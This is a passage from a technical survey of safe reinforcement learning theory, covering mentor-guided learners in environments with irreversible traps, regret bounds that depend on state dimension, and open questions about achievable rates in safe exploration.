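A mentor who knows the environment can resolve the two-world problem with a single answer. Plaut and colleagues use such a mentor to prove a sublinear regret bound for MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no restarts. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, with both starting from the same state. If the learner falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, its regret therefore includes all the reward it loses afterwards.

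The learner never observes rewards, only what the mentor would do in the states where it asks. At each step it does the following:

1. Predict what the mentor would do in the present state.
2. Look for an earlier state within a distance $\varepsilon$ in which the mentor chose the predicted action.
3. If there is one, take that action. With a small probability, also ask the mentor, to improve later predictions.
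4. If there is none, ask the mentor and follow the answer.

This relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action was right in one state, taking it in a state at distance $r$ adds at most $Lr$ to the risk of catastrophe, for some constant $L$. The learner asks the mentor whenever no suitable earlier state is within distance $\varepsilon$, so a wrong prediction adds at most $L\varepsilon$. The learner chooses $\varepsilon$ small enough that the total added risk goes to zero as the run gets longer.

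The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that isn't too complex. For $n$-dimensional states, both the regret and the number of questions are then of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors and constants. Over a million steps, this is about 32,000 in one dimension, 100,000 in two and 530,000 in ten. With ten dimensions, the bound allows the learner to ask for help on more than half of all steps. The rate is poor because the learner needs answers that cover the whole space closely enough, and the number required grows exponentially with the dimension.

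The guarantee for the total risk is also useful only for very long runs. In two dimensions, with every other constant set to 1, a run must be longer than about $10^{17}$ steps for the bound on the added risk to fall below 5%.

Plaut and colleagues also assume that the learner can measure exactly how similar two states are. This amounts to assuming a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem. Without local generalization, a learner that rarely asks for help can't avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class, because the mentor's answer in one state could be disastrous in another.

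A learner that matches its mentor may still do much worse than the best policy. If the mentor never uses the second action in the good world, the learner incurs no regret for not using it. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier work by Kosoy shows that a learner can do better than a suboptimal mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result requires a finite state space, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

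Cohen and colleagues propose a Bayesian agent called Mentee for general computable environments. It hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. However, it reasons over all computable environments, so any implementation has to approximate it.

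### Impossible or only unproved?

The two-world argument and the theorem on asymptotically optimal agents apply to every algorithm, so a learner can avoid them only with more information or a weaker goal. Moldovan and Abbeel's NP-hardness result limits what a learner can compute rather than what it can find out. Their stricter condition avoids this limit but allows less exploration.

For smooth nonlinear systems, whether a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ depends on the class of functions. As in constrained MDPs, a learner with such regret would need only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The lower bound for the Matérn kernel rules out regret this low, even without a safety constraint. With six dimensions and $\nu = 5/2$, regret must be at least of order $T^{0.77}$, which is about 43,000 for a million steps. For the squared exponential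 kernel, the lower bound is compatible with $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem of Prajapat and colleagues doesn't show that a safe learner can reach either rate. It bounds the loss only over a finite planning horizon, and they expect an infinite horizon to need more advanced tools. Its tolerance also can't fall below a fixed multiple of the largest possible noise, and a fixed loss over each horizon would add up in proportion to $T$. In LQR, the learner averages out the noise, so its errors keep shrinking. The lower bounds don't rule out the same for nonlinear systems, so the limitation may come from the proof rather than from safe learning.

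We also don't know how much a learner without a mentor could learn from mistakes that are serious but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful with food after a bad case of food poisoning. The two-world argument doesn't rule out this kind of learning, because it applies only when nothing the learner can safely experience gives any warning of the trap.
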